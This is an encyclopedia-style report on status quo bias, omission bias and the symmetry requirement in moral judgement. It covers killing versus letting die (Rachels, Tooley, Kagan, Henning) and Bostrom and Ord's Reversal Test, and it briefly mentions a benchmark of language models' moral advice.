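# Status quo bias and symmetry in moral judgement

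## What status quo bias and moral symmetry are

Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer an option because it is already in place. Economists and psychologists have documented it since the 1980s in choices about investments, insurance and electricity supply. Moral philosophers took an interest because many moral judgements seem to show a similar preference, with people tolerating an outcome that happens by itself but objecting to the same outcome when somebody causes it. Some philosophers regard this as a mistake and appeal to symmetry, the idea that two cases deserve the same verdict when they don't differ in any morally important way. Others think there can be a moral reason to favour something because it already exists or is already under way.

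Suppose an operation might relieve a patient's condition but carries some risk. In one version, the operation hasn't been arranged, and the doctor has to say whether to book it. In the other, it is scheduled for Thursday, and the doctor has to say whether to cancel it. The patient's illness and the risks and benefits of surgery are the same in both. A doctor who advises "do nothing" both times therefore advises against surgery in the first version and for it in the second. The example comes from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test of whether language models give moral advice of this kind. Hospitals face similar choices. In the vignette trial *Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions*, some respondents chose freely who should get the last intensive-care bed, while others learned that it was already reserved for a patient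 awaiting planned surgery.

### The four pairs of answers

Each version of the operation story comes with a yes-or-no question, and "yes" always means stepping in. That leaves four possible pairs of answers.

| Not yet booked: book it? | Already booked: cancel it? | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Surgery in both versions |
| No | Yes | No surgery in either version |
| No | No | Surgery only if it was already booked |
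| Yes | Yes | Surgery only if it was not already booked |

A doctor who gives the first pair wants the patient to have the operation, and a doctor who gives the second wants the patient to avoid it. One of them may be badly wrong, but each consistently favours one outcome. A doctor who says "no" twice or "yes" twice sounds consistent but favours opposite outcomes. Lee and colleagues classify the double "no" as omission bias and the double "yes" as action bias, and they add that their measure does not imply that acting or refraining is morally superior.

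Answering "no" both times can also be reasonable. A doctor who thinks the cases for and against surgery are exactly balanced has no reason to intervene either time, and the yes-or-no format doesn't allow the answer "it makes no difference". The pattern is more worrying when the doctor thinks one outcome is clearly better.

The symmetry requirement is that two cases must get the same verdict if they differ only in morally irrelevant ways, where a verdict is a judgement about which outcome should come about. Verdicts are defined by outcome because someone who says "leave things alone" in both cases is also, in a sense, giving the same verdict twice. The requirement alone doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake. To fault the doctor who says "no" twice, a critic also needs the premise that a booking is morally irrelevant. Someone who thinks a booking matters, perhaps because the patient has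 been counting on it, can accept the requirement and reject that premise. Most of the disagreement is about premises of this kind.

For the same reason, the word "frame", which Lee and colleagues use for the two versions, needs some care. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by a change in how the same options are described. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) gives the example of credit card companies, which lobbied to have the gap between the cash price and the card price labelled a "cash discount" and not a "credit card surcharge". The two prices are the same under either label, so a shopper who resents the surcharge but doesn't mind missing the discount is responding to the wording. In the two versions of the story, however, the situations themselves differ, because a place on Thursday's list is a fact about the hospital. Calling the difference mere framing assumes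 that this fact has no moral weight, which the other side denies.

### Status quo, default and inaction

The status quo is the current state of affairs. The default is what will happen if nobody makes a further decision. Inaction is a particular person's letting events run their course. In ordinary life the three usually coincide, and writers often treat them as the same thing. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, which named the bias, describe the status quo alternative as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". *Patient Inertia and the Status Quo Bias*, a psychological study of why patients fail to follow medical advice, defines status quo bias as the tendency to select the default.

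The operation already pulls these ideas apart. In both versions the patient has not had surgery, so as far as the patient's body goes the status quo is the same. Only the default differs. A doctor who simply wants to leave the body as it is will refuse to book and will also cancel, which is the second pair in the table, one of the two that looked free of bias. Paired questions like these can catch a preference for inaction and miss a preference for the status quo. (One might reply that the booking is itself part of the status quo. How to settle such disputes is a problem of its own.)

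Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, wrote short stories to separate a preference for the status quo from a preference for inaction. Frank owns shares in Company B. His investment manager asks whether he would object to a switch into Company A, and he does not object, so his holdings change without any action on his part. Henry owns shares in Company A, is asked about a switch into Company B, and keeps his shares by objecting. Each man later finds that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had made the other choice. Earlier stories had compared only a man who sold with a man who did nothing, so nobody could tell whether readers were reacting to the sale or to the change in what the man owned.

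Laws can have the same structure. A statute with an expiry date is the status quo while it is in force, but it lapses unless legislators renew it. Ritov and Baron mention such "sunset" laws as a way to counter the pull of inaction, but worry that they may go too far against the status quo. They suggest a more neutral approach of requiring a decision either way, which leaves a status quo but no default.

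There can also be a default without a status quo. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes how two American states offered motorists the same choice between a cheaper insurance policy that restricted the right to sue and a more expensive one that did not. Drivers in New Jersey got the cheaper policy unless they asked for the other, while drivers in Pennsylvania got the more expensive one unless they asked for the other. For someone buying a first policy, neither option is the status quo, but each state has made one of them the default.

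Default and inaction are harder to separate, but they differ. A person can bring about the default outcome by acting. The laboratory experiment *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* relies on this by keeping the options and the default the same across two treatments that differ only in whether the subject makes an active choice, which takes one click of a button. A person can also do nothing and still not get the default, because someone else steps in. If the first doctor leaves Thursday's operation alone and a second doctor cancels it, the default has not come about even though the first doctor did nothing.

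"Doing nothing" also describes a person's behaviour, not the outcome. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who has hit and badly injured a deer. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend will do so only if the driver says to, and in the other the friend will do so unless the driver objects. If the driver stays silent, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and is killed quickly in the second.

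### Two definitions of status quo bias

The literature contains two definitions of status quo bias, and the difference between them affects the whole debate. Bostrom and Ord define it as an "inappropriate (irrational)" preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) defines it as a disposition to prefer some state of affairs because it is the status quo, and stipulates that a "bias" need not be irrational.

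Because of their narrower definition, Bostrom and Ord set aside one of the best-known experiments in the field. Researchers gave students either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, at random, and then let them swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although half would be expected to prefer the other gift. Bostrom and Ord think this may not be status quo bias. The students may have become fond of their mugs within minutes, and keeping a mug for that reason is not irrational. Bostrom and Ord are concerned with a cognitive error, in which a judge wrongly rates one option as better than another because it is the status quo. They add that fondness is a weaker excuse in ethics, where the task is to assess the options soundly, not to report personal likings.

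On Nebel's definition, whether a preference shows status quo bias depends on its motive. One good piece of evidence is whether the person would keep the preference after learning that the favoured outcome was not the status quo. If not, the preference probably shows status quo bias; otherwise, it probably does not. The status quo need not be the only motive. Nebel argues that people in these experiments rarely have just one feature of an option in mind, and that the usual explanations of the bias, such as a dislike of losses, involve other motives anyway.

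An American might oppose moving to the metric system because the change would be expensive. If the United States already used the metric system, the expense would be a reason not to switch back, and the preference would presumably disappear. The preference therefore looks like status quo bias by the counterfactual test, even though the reason for it is sound. Nebel lists transition costs among the considerations that often justify keeping things as they are. On Bostrom and Ord's definition, the preference is not biased because it is not irrational.

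If irrationality is part of the meaning of "status quo bias", then the bias is irrational by definition, and an experimenter cannot report it without first showing that the subjects were making a mistake. On the neutral definition, an experiment can establish that people lean towards the status quo, and whether they are wrong to do so is a separate question. It is a mistake to measure the bias in the neutral sense and then condemn it in the sense that implies irrationality.

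Philosophers disagree about whether the neutral sense of "bias" is proper English. Thomas Kelly, in a book on the nature of bias, distinguished a pejorative sense of the word from a non-pejorative one. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the non-pejorative sense, and Kelly's reply, *In defense of bias* (2025), resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use is a misuse. Practical writers already accept the neutral sense. *Nudging Immunity*, which argues for vaccinating schoolchildren by default, keeps the word while granting that the tendencies psychologists call biases are "not necessarily irrational". From here on, this report uses "status quo bias" in Nebel's neutral sense, except when discussing writers who define it as irrational.

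### Omission bias, loss aversion and the endowment effect

Omission bias is a tendency to judge harm caused by inaction as less bad than equal harm caused by action, or to prefer inaction for that reason. In the standard example, a person refuses a vaccine that has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disease, even though they have a 10 per cent chance of catching it otherwise. They accept the larger risk to avoid bringing on the smaller one. Like "status quo bias", the term can be read as implying a mistake. Bostrom and Ord say that omission bias shows itself when someone prefers the more harmful outcome of an omission, even where presumably no moral constraint on action applies.

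Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Kahneman and colleagues put the ratio at about two to one for small or moderate sums of money, so losing $50 hurts roughly as much as gaining $100 pleases. The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more after coming to own it, so that people demand more to sell it than they would pay to get it.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler describe an economist they knew who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and saw it rise to $200 at auction. He drank a bottle now and then, but would neither sell his wine nor buy more at $200. The gap between his buying and selling prices is the endowment effect, and his refusal to trade in either direction is status quo bias. The three explain both by loss aversion, since losing a bottle would hurt him more than gaining one would please him. Omission bias is a rival explanation for some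 of this behaviour, because doing nothing also means keeping the wine.

### Four positions

One position holds that equivalent options must be judged alike, and that two options can be equivalent even if one is already in place or is the default. Its defenders differ in how widely they apply it. Bostrom and Ord apply their Reversal Test, a check for irrational attachment to the present level of something, to judgements about consequences, and they leave open whether there are also moral constraints on what one may do. James Rachels and Michael Tooley went further and concluded that killing is in general no worse than letting die, as Henning (2025) recounts in *Killing, letting die, and normative inertia*.

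The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended conservatism about value, the claim that we have reason to keep valuable existing things even when equal or better replacements are available. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that had to move to make way for a strip mine. Government planners offered scores of layouts for the new town, and the residents chose one extraordinarily like the old town's winding one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser count this choice as status quo bias. A conservative about value could say that the residents were trying to keep something they had reason to cherish.

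The doing/allowing distinction is the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm. In its test case, a runaway trolley will kill one person unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill a different person. Many philosophers think the bystander may not turn it. Shelly Kagan, a critic of the distinction, has challenged its defenders to say what is so special about doing harm.

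Normative inertia, the claim that changing course needs a stronger justification than staying on course, avoids that challenge. Henning agrees that the bystander may not turn the trolley, but does not try to show that killing is worse than letting die. On this view, the bystander would need a reason to think that turning the trolley makes things better, and replacing one death with another would not improve things. The same rule would excuse the doctor who says "do nothing" twice, provided that the reasons for and against the operation really are balanced.

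## The case for judging equivalent options alike

The symmetry view starts from the rule that like cases should be treated alike, which hardly anyone rejects. Moral philosophers often express this rule through supervenience, the thesis that two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who helped bring the term into ethics, used the example of St Francis in *The Language of Morals* (1952). Someone who calls St Francis a good man cannot consistently add that another man might have behaved in exactly the same way, in exactly the same circumstances, without being good.

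Hare's related rule for moral judgements is universalizability. Anyone who judges an act wrong must judge every relevantly similar act wrong too, regardless of who does it and who suffers from it. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagined a man who owes money and is inclined to say that he ought to send his own debtor to prison, as the law allows. If that is right, the man's creditor ought to send him to prison too. He can avoid that conclusion only by finding a relevant difference between the two debts, and the fact that one of them is his own does not count.

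Neither rule by itself faults a person who judges killing and letting die differently, or a booked operation and an unbooked one. But that person has to explain which feature of the situation changes the verdict, and accept that the feature matters in other cases too, including inconvenient ones. Defenders of symmetry think that "it was going to happen anyway" and "I only let it happen" fail as explanations, though they have argued this mostly about killing and letting die.

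### Killing and letting die

In December 1973 the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors to stop extraordinary treatment of a dying patient if the patient or family wished it. *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975) urged doctors to reconsider. It described a patient with incurable throat cancer who has a few days to live, is in terrible pain and asks for an end to it. Suppose the doctor withholds treatment because it would be wrong to prolong the agony. The patient may then die more slowly, and suffer more, than after a lethal injection. The wish to avoid prolonging the agony is therefore a stronger reason for giving the injection than for withholding treatment.

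Rachels also discussed babies born with both Down's syndrome and an intestinal blockage that a fairly simple operation could clear. Sometimes the parents and the doctor decided not to operate, and the baby died. Babies with Down's syndrome and no blockage lived, because nobody was prepared to kill them. Rachels thought this was absurd whatever one believes about the value of such lives, because the adults were making a judgement about Down's syndrome, but the state of the baby's intestines determined whether the baby lived. This is perhaps his most direct argument against following the default, since everyone involved would agree that a blocked intestine doesn't determine whether a life is worth living.

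Rachels suspected that people put up with such results because they believe killing is worse in itself than letting die. To test this belief, he wrote two stories meant to differ only in that respect. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he walks in, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the head back under, but he doesn't need to, and he watches the boy drown. Since the boy dies in both stories, the comparison is between the men's conduct. Rachels argued that if killing were worse in itself, Jones could say in his defence that he only let the boy die, and this would carry some weight, but Rachels thought it carried none.

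Rachels argued that so many people believe killing is worse than letting die because they blame the act for what is due to the motive. The killings they hear about are mostly murders, while the cases of letting die they hear about mostly involve doctors acting out of kindness.

In *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), Rachels argued that any two acts are morally equivalent if the reasons for and against them are the same. He held that killing is wrong mainly because the victim loses their life, that letting someone die is wrong mainly for the same reason, and that both do the same kind of harm to friends and family. He concluded that killing and letting die are equivalent. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the reasons are the same. Rachels conceded that he could support this claim only inductively, since someone might yet find a relevant difference he had missed.

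Rachels examined several proposed moral differences between killing and letting die, two of them from the philosopher Richard Trammell. Trammell argued that a person can completely fulfil the duty not to kill, whereas nobody can save everyone who needs saving. Rachels replied that this limits how many people each of us must save but does not weaken the duty to those we can save. Trammell also argued that someone who fails to rescue a person leaves open the chance that somebody else will. Rachels replied that this is true of failing to save someone but not of letting them die, because a person whom somebody else rescues has not died. Nor did he think that the moral question depends entirely on whether the agent does something, since people can insult an acquaintance by not shaking hands and commit tax fraud by not reporting income. I find these replies convincing, but each answers only a particular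 proposal.

Michael Tooley reached the same conclusion through a principle about causes. In *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley (1972) compared not starting a causal process that normally leads to some outcome with stopping the process before the outcome occurs. His "moral symmetry principle" holds that there is no moral difference between the two if nothing else of moral importance depends on starting or stopping the process, the agent's motive is the same, and stopping the process takes minimal effort. In *An Irrelevant Consideration*, Tooley (1980) restated the principle to say that, for people who want the outcome to happen, starting the process is morally equivalent to deliberately not stopping it.

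Tooley imagined two brothers who have each decided, independently, to kill their rich and nasty father. One puts poison in the father's whiskey. The other, who was about to do the same, sees him do it and lets the father drink, although he has an antidote. Tooley thought the brothers had done equally wrong. Helen Frowe, who defends the distinction between killing and letting die, grants that his analysis of this case seems fairly compelling.

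The conditions in the principle matter because killing and letting die often differ in other ways. People who kill usually want their victim dead, while people who fail to help may just be lazy. Refraining from murder takes no effort, but a rescue can be expensive or dangerous. An attack is also likely to be fatal, whereas a person whom one bystander ignores may survive some other way. Tooley could therefore agree that killing is generally worse than letting die and still deny that the distinction itself makes it worse.

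Philip Devine objected that the moral symmetry principle leads to monstrous conclusions. Refusing to give an enemy information, knowing that the enemy will torture a child until you do, surely isn't equivalent to torturing a child to make the enemy talk. Tooley agreed that his principle doesn't make them equivalent, because it concerns causal processes and not other people's choices. A person can accept it and still think that the duty not to torture is stronger than the duty to prevent others from torturing. Consequentialists, who judge acts entirely by their results, have to accept the principle, but those who accept it need not be consequentialists.

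Tooley then replaced the enemy with a machine that contains a child and a military secret. In one version, the machine will torture the child and destroy the secret unless somebody pushes a button, which would free the child but send the secret to the enemy. In the other, the machine will free the child and send the secret unless somebody pushes the button, which would torture the child and destroy the secret. Only the default differs between the versions, as with the booked and unbooked operations. Tooley saw no moral difference between protecting the secret by leaving the button alone and protecting it by pushing the button. He admitted that some philosophers would call this view monstrous too, and that his principle does not quite entail it.

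In Tooley's best-known example, a machine holds two children, John and Mary. If someone pushes a button, John dies and Mary lives; otherwise, Mary dies and John lives. Tooley thought it would be best to flip a coin, so that each child has an equal chance. Failing that, he thought it made no difference whether one pushed the button.

The trolley case that divides Henning from Tooley has the same form, and it shows the force of Kagan's challenge. The harm is the same and the motive can be the same, so neither explains what would be special about doing harm. Even Henning, who would not turn the trolley, says that the search for a special feature has not produced a convincing answer. *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (McMahan, 1993) raised a related doubt about a choice between killing one person and letting two die. Letting the two die loses a whole extra life, with all the good in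 it, and McMahan found it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than that. Philosophers have offered accounts of what is special about doing harm, and the strength of the symmetry view depends on the strength of the objections to them.

### What matched pairs can prove

Rachels's cousins and Tooley's brothers are matched pairs of cases that differ in only one factor. If the verdict is the same for both cases, the author concludes that the factor has no moral importance. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1976) set out the method with a pair of her own in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*. Alfred, who wants his wife dead, puts cleaning fluid in her coffee. Bert also wants his wife dead, and when she puts cleaning fluid in her own coffee by mistake, he withholds the antidote. Bert seems as bad as Alfred.

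Thomson then showed that the same reasoning can lead to a silly conclusion. Alfrieda kills a man by cutting off his head. Bertha, wanting a man dead, punches him on the nose, knowing that he has a peculiar condition and the punch will kill him. Bertha's act is as bad as Alfrieda's, but it would be odd to conclude that cutting off people's heads is no worse than punching them on the nose. Rachels could answer that beheading isn't worse in itself, and is normally worse only because it normally kills. That is a fair reply about beheading, but the question at issue is whether the same is true of killing, and a single pair of stories can't answer it.

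Another weakness of Rachels's pair is that Jones's intentions may account for nearly all of the horror readers feel, since he went into the bathroom to commit murder and stood ready to finish the job. Readers could therefore miss a smaller difference between drowning a child and watching one drown.

Kagan found a more general problem with the method, which he called the additive fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argued that people who reason from matched pairs assume that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. If that were so, killing would be worse than letting die by the same amount, *k*, in every case. Since the other factors cancel out within a pair, a single pair would be enough to measure *k*. If Smith and Jones are equally bad, *k* is zero, and killing is never worse in itself.

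This reasoning faces a problem because other pairs give a different answer. Trammell compared someone who will lose $1,000 unless he shoots a stranger with someone who can save a stranger's life by paying $1,000. The cost is the same and the stranger dies if the person keeps the money, yet shooting the stranger seems much worse than refusing to pay. If *k* is constant, this pair shows that killing is always worse in itself than letting die, while the cousins show that it never is. Rachels initially shared the intuition about Trammell's pair, but came to distrust it because the same combination of lives and money results either way. This reason appeals to the symmetry view, so it cannot be evidence for that view.

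Moral factors often don't add up in this simple way. Deceiving people is a serious matter in a witness box but no fault at a poker table. If someone compared two poker players, one who bluffs and one who doesn't, and found no moral difference between them, it wouldn't follow that deception never matters. Killing may likewise make a difference in some settings and not in others. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, points out that additivity also rules out "organic unities", wholes whose value differs from the sum of their parts' values. He argues, however, that additivity is a significant assumption only where the parts could exist independently.

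The additive fallacy is a problem for both sides, since a defender of the doing/allowing distinction can't conclude from one persuasive pair of cases that killing is worse everywhere. It is a bigger problem for the symmetry view. Rachels and Tooley claim that the difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself, so a single exception would refute them, whereas their opponents need only some cases in which it does. The objection is also somewhat more credible coming from Kagan, who rejects the doing/allowing distinction himself and was criticising an argument for his own side.

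### Two choices or one

Malm's *Between the Horns of the Negative-Positive Duty Debate* described the stand-off that these examples had produced by 1989. Some philosophers held that duties not to cause harm are stricter than duties to prevent it, others held that the duties are equivalent, and each side had persuasive examples that the other found hard to answer. Malm attributed the stand-off to differences in the structure of the examples. Killing and letting die may look equally bad when one person kills and another, facing a separate choice, lets someone die, yet still differ when one person must choose between them.

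Henning illustrates the point with trolley cases. In each one below, a bystander can use a switch, and the people involved do not differ in any relevant way. The last column gives Henning's judgements.

| Case | If the bystander does nothing | If the bystander uses the switch | What the bystander should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting die or letting live | One person dies | Nobody dies | Use the switch |
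| Killing or letting live | Nobody dies | One person dies | Leave it alone |
| Killing or letting die | One person dies | A different person dies | Leave it alone |
| All three options | One person dies | A different person dies on one side track; nobody dies on the other | Send the trolley down the empty track |

The top two rows are a matched pair of the kind that Rachels and Tooley used. It is wrong to let someone die when the side track is empty, and it is wrong to send a harmless trolley into someone, as Henning accepts. But this doesn't tell us what to do in the third row, where somebody will die whatever the bystander does and Henning rules out only the killing.

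The row with three options shows that the number of deaths isn't the explanation. As in the row above, the bystander can let one person die or kill another, but now there is also an empty track. Henning suggests that killing and letting die differ little morally when the person could have chosen an option in which everybody survived, although he isn't certain that the difference disappears entirely.

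Smith and Jones each had an option in which nobody died. Smith could have left his cousin alone, and Jones could have lifted the boy out of the water. Tooley's two brothers had such an option too. These stories are therefore good evidence that letting someone die can be as wrong as killing when nobody has to die, but weak evidence about cases in which somebody has to die.

Tooley's example of John and Mary belongs with the third row, and his moral symmetry principle doesn't cover it. The principle applies only if starting or stopping the process has no other morally significant consequences. Pushing the button kills John but also saves Mary, so this condition fails. Tooley's verdict that it doesn't matter whether one pushes the button rests on a separate judgement about the case, and Henning's judgement about his trolley is the opposite. A defender of symmetry can still press Kagan's challenge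 here, asking why the child whom the machine happens to threaten should be the one to die. The challenge does not depend on matched pairs, and it is a stronger argument for symmetry in these cases than the cousins are. (Malm's own answer is normative inertia, which Henning develops.)

### Which verdict to revise

If a critic shows that two cases are relevantly alike, the symmetry requirement rules out judging them differently, but it doesn't determine which judgement was mistaken. Kumar and May (2019) make this point in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, using Shai Danziger and colleagues' study of parole decisions. Judges granted parole to about 65 per cent of applicants soon after a meal and to almost none just before one. The data are equally compatible with hungry judges being too harsh, as popular accounts often conclude, and with well-fed judges being too lenient. Kumar and May add that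 one study would not be enough to establish the effect.

The general argument has an empirical premise, that a certain difference is the main reason someone judges two similar cases differently, and a normative premise, that this difference is morally irrelevant. It concludes that at least one of the person's two beliefs is unjustified. To decide which belief to give up, the person needs to be more confident of one than of the other. Suppose Frank condemns dog fighting but approves of factory farming, and finds that he does so only because dogs are familiar to him. He can condemn both or approve of both. If his independent reasons for thinking dog fighting is wrong are better than his reasons for approving of factory farming, he should condemn factory farming too.

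Rachels's two articles on killing and letting die treat them as morally equivalent, but move people's judgements in opposite directions. His article on euthanasia addressed doctors who already accepted that they may sometimes let a patient die. If killing is no worse, a lethal injection for the same patient is acceptable too. His article on famine started from the judgement that killing is terrible. If letting people starve is no better, those who could easily help and don't are far more to blame than they suppose. The directions differ because Rachels expected his readers to keep a different judgement in each article.

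In a 1972 article, Tooley argued in a third way, from a permissible omission to a permissible act. He imagined a chemical that would make a kitten grow into a cat with the mental abilities of an adult human, and held that withholding it from a kitten would not be seriously wrong. By the moral symmetry principle, it would then not be seriously wrong to interrupt the process in a kitten that had been injected by accident, provided that the kitten hadn't yet developed those abilities. Tooley concluded that the potential to develop such abilities doesn't give a human fetus a right to life either. An opponent who is sure that interrupting the process would be wrong can reject the principle or reconsider whether withholding the chemical is permissible.

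The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have studied how people make such revisions, which they call moral consistency reasoning. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, recounts their main example, from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapsed at the door of a Norwegian family. The mother admired him but thought they must give him up, because the Nazis would murder them all if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The idea of sacrificing Marius appalled her. She could see no relevant difference between the two young men, and the family decided to do everything they could to rescue Jan.

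Campbell and Kumar call her original judgements practically inconsistent, which means that they would have led to incompatible actions if the two cases had been the same. The judgements did not logically contradict each other, since they were about different people. She could also have become consistent by deciding that the family in Oslo should hand over Marius, but she went the other way because she was much surer about her son.

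A person in her position can also look for a difference that nobody has mentioned. Paulo illustrates this with Peter Singer's argument that people who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child should also give money to save distant children from starvation. Many people feel that only the child in the pond has a claim on them. They may suggest that distance explains this, then find on reflection that distance seems unimportant. They may next suggest that many other people could help the starving child. Singer replied by adding idle bystanders to the pond case, which does not seem to weaken the duty to rescue the drowning child. The search continues until someone finds a difference that justifies the two verdicts or changes one of them. Like the person who says that distance matters, defenders of the doing/allowing distinction have proposed a difference and have to show that it justifies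 different verdicts.

How people resolve an inconsistency can also depend on where they started. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, discuss experiments about two ways of saving five people from a trolley, by pushing a large man off a footbridge or by pulling a switch that sends the trolley towards one person. Most people object to the push and accept the switch, but participants who first judge the push wrong are more likely to say that pulling the switch is wrong too. Others have called this an irrational effect of question order, but Kumar and May think that participants are probably trying to treat like cases alike. If so, they become more consistent by condemning both acts, but approving of both would have been just as consistent, so their consistency is no evidence that they reached the right answer.

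When someone must either kill one person or let another die, the two options can't both be forbidden, unless a person can be in a position where everything they could do is wrong. So someone who thinks that pushing Tooley's button is morally equivalent to leaving it alone has to say that both are permissible. If the killing and the letting die occur in separate cases, or a harmless option is available, equivalence doesn't determine which verdict to revise.

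The symmetry view is most demanding in cases such as famine relief. Philippa Foot had written that it would be nonsense to think that only the law distinguishes letting people in poor countries starve from sending them poisoned food. Trammell complained that if the two were equivalent, hardly anyone could justify buying a record, since the five dollars could always feed another hungry person. Rachels accepted this consequence. He also argued that we should distrust the intuition that killing is much worse, because it suits well-off people to believe it. They lose little by never killing anyone and gain a great deal from a strict ban on killing, whereas a strict duty to save lives would require them to give up their way of life, and they are not themselves at risk of starving. Someone who agrees with Trammell can reply that Rachels's conclusion about spending is so implausible that killing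 and letting die must differ, even if nobody has yet said how.

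## The Reversal Test and the Double Reversal Test

The arguments about killing and letting die concern what a person may do, while the Oxford philosophers Bostrom and Ord were interested in which outcomes are good. In their 2006 article, they suppose that scientists have found a medically safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence, perhaps by genetic engineering, and consider whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance. Many writers had thought not. Some feared that cleverer people would get bored sooner or invent deadlier weapons, and others feared that only the rich would get the treatment.

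Nobody can settle this by calculation, because the effects on society are very hard to foresee and would be hard to evaluate even if foreseen. People therefore rely partly on intuition, and Bostrom and Ord suspected that their opponents' intuitions favoured whatever level of intelligence people happen to have now. They realised that their opponents could in turn accuse them of favouring anything new. Hofmann (2019), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, points out that optimism and pessimism about new technology both rest on scarce evidence. Bostrom and Ord devised two tests to get past these mutual accusations.

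### Moving the quantity the other way

The Reversal Test applies to proposals to change a quantity such as intelligence, lifespan or a speed limit. A critic who thinks that raising the quantity would have bad consequences overall passes the test if the critic thinks that lowering it would be good. A critic who thinks that both changes would be bad has to explain why the present level can't be improved on. If the critic can't do so, Bostrom and Ord say, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, which they define as irrational.

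The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) uses a speed limit of 60 miles per hour as an example. People who oppose raising it to 70 and also oppose lowering it to 50 have to justify their belief that 60 is best. Similarly, most people who oppose raising intelligence would presumably also oppose lowering it, even by a safe method.

A level is a local optimum if a small change in either direction would make things worse. Bostrom and Ord argue that such levels are rare. On a dial with 100 settings, for example, results might peak at 20, 55 and 80 and get worse with distance from the nearest peak. At any of the other 97 settings, one step in the right direction would improve things. If nothing else is known about where the dial is, there is a 3 per cent chance that it is at a peak. Someone who opposes both a step up and a step down is claiming that the dial is at a peak, and should have a reason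 for thinking so.

The argument is weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose the dial moves only in steps of ten settings, and the three peaks are equally high, with even slopes. Anyone within four settings of a peak is then worse off after a move in either direction, because even a move toward the peak overshoots it. This is true of 27 settings out of 100, so opposing both changes is much less surprising.

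The 3 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that nobody has been steering the dial. A government that sets a speed limit has presumably thought about both journey times and crashes, and can change the limit if it works badly. Bostrom and Ord say that the tests may change fewer minds about economic policy than about changing human beings. They suggest that people might be less biased about economic policy because they have more experience of changing it. Another possible explanation is that governments have already moved many policies closer to a peak.

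### What failing the test shows

Philosophical Disquisitions calls the Reversal Test "pretty banal" on its face, because it only requires people to justify their beliefs. But people usually expect whoever proposes a change to make the case for it. Once the proposer has given some reason for the change, the test shifts the burden to those who resist it.

Failing to meet the burden is a reason to suspect bias but does not prove it, since a person may have a good reason and express it badly. Nor does failure show which judgement to give up, because a critic could become consistent by deciding that less intelligence would be better. Someone who gives a good answer has removed one ground for doubting their judgement, but has not proved that the status quo is best.

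Bostrom and Ord also make the stronger claim that if people change their minds after taking the test, their earlier judgements were biased, because the test is supposed to remove status quo bias. This doesn't follow. People might instead have changed their minds because the question made them think of a new consideration, or because they felt pressure to give a tidy answer.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement partly because he thinks parents should be open to children they haven't designed. Bostrom and Ord think his view may pass the Reversal Test, because Sandel seems to believe that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. They are more critical of the US President's Council on Bioethics. Its report *Beyond Therapy* expressed doubts about much longer lives and then asked whether people already live too long. The council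 said it would not favour shorter lives, but also denied that the present average is ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that it then dropped the subject, and say that if it believed both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, it should have explained why.

### Evolution and inherited wisdom

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways of meeting the burden, and they think that none of them works for intelligence.

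Evolution can explain why a trait is already at its best level. The average ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to optimal, because natural selection would have eliminated hearts that were much too big or too small. Anyone who thinks the average human heart is the wrong size therefore has to explain why.

The argument is much weaker for intelligence, because human circumstances have changed. A sweet tooth helped people who were in danger of starving, but it harms people who can buy sweets whenever they like. Reading, arithmetic and long periods of abstract thought are far more useful now than they were on the savannah. Some drawbacks of a larger brain have also shrunk. It needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution may also have missed some improvements, especially those that require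 several mutations at once. And natural selection favours traits that spread genes, whether or not they make lives go well, so a capacity for cruelty may once have been adaptive.

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) later developed these points in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. They propose that anyone who recommends an enhancement should explain why humans haven't already evolved it. A larger or more active brain does fairly well by this standard. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of body mass but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, so food shortages could explain why our ancestors' brains weren't bigger. Drugs that keep people awake do less well, because sleep has functions besides saving energy that scientists don't fully understand.

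The Reversal Test puts the burden of proof on people who resist a change, whereas this challenge puts it on the person who proposes one. The two are compatible because the 2006 article assumes that the treatment is medically safe and considers its wider consequences, while the later article considers how likely a treatment is to be safe and effective. A critic could accept everything in the 2006 article and still refuse every treatment currently available.

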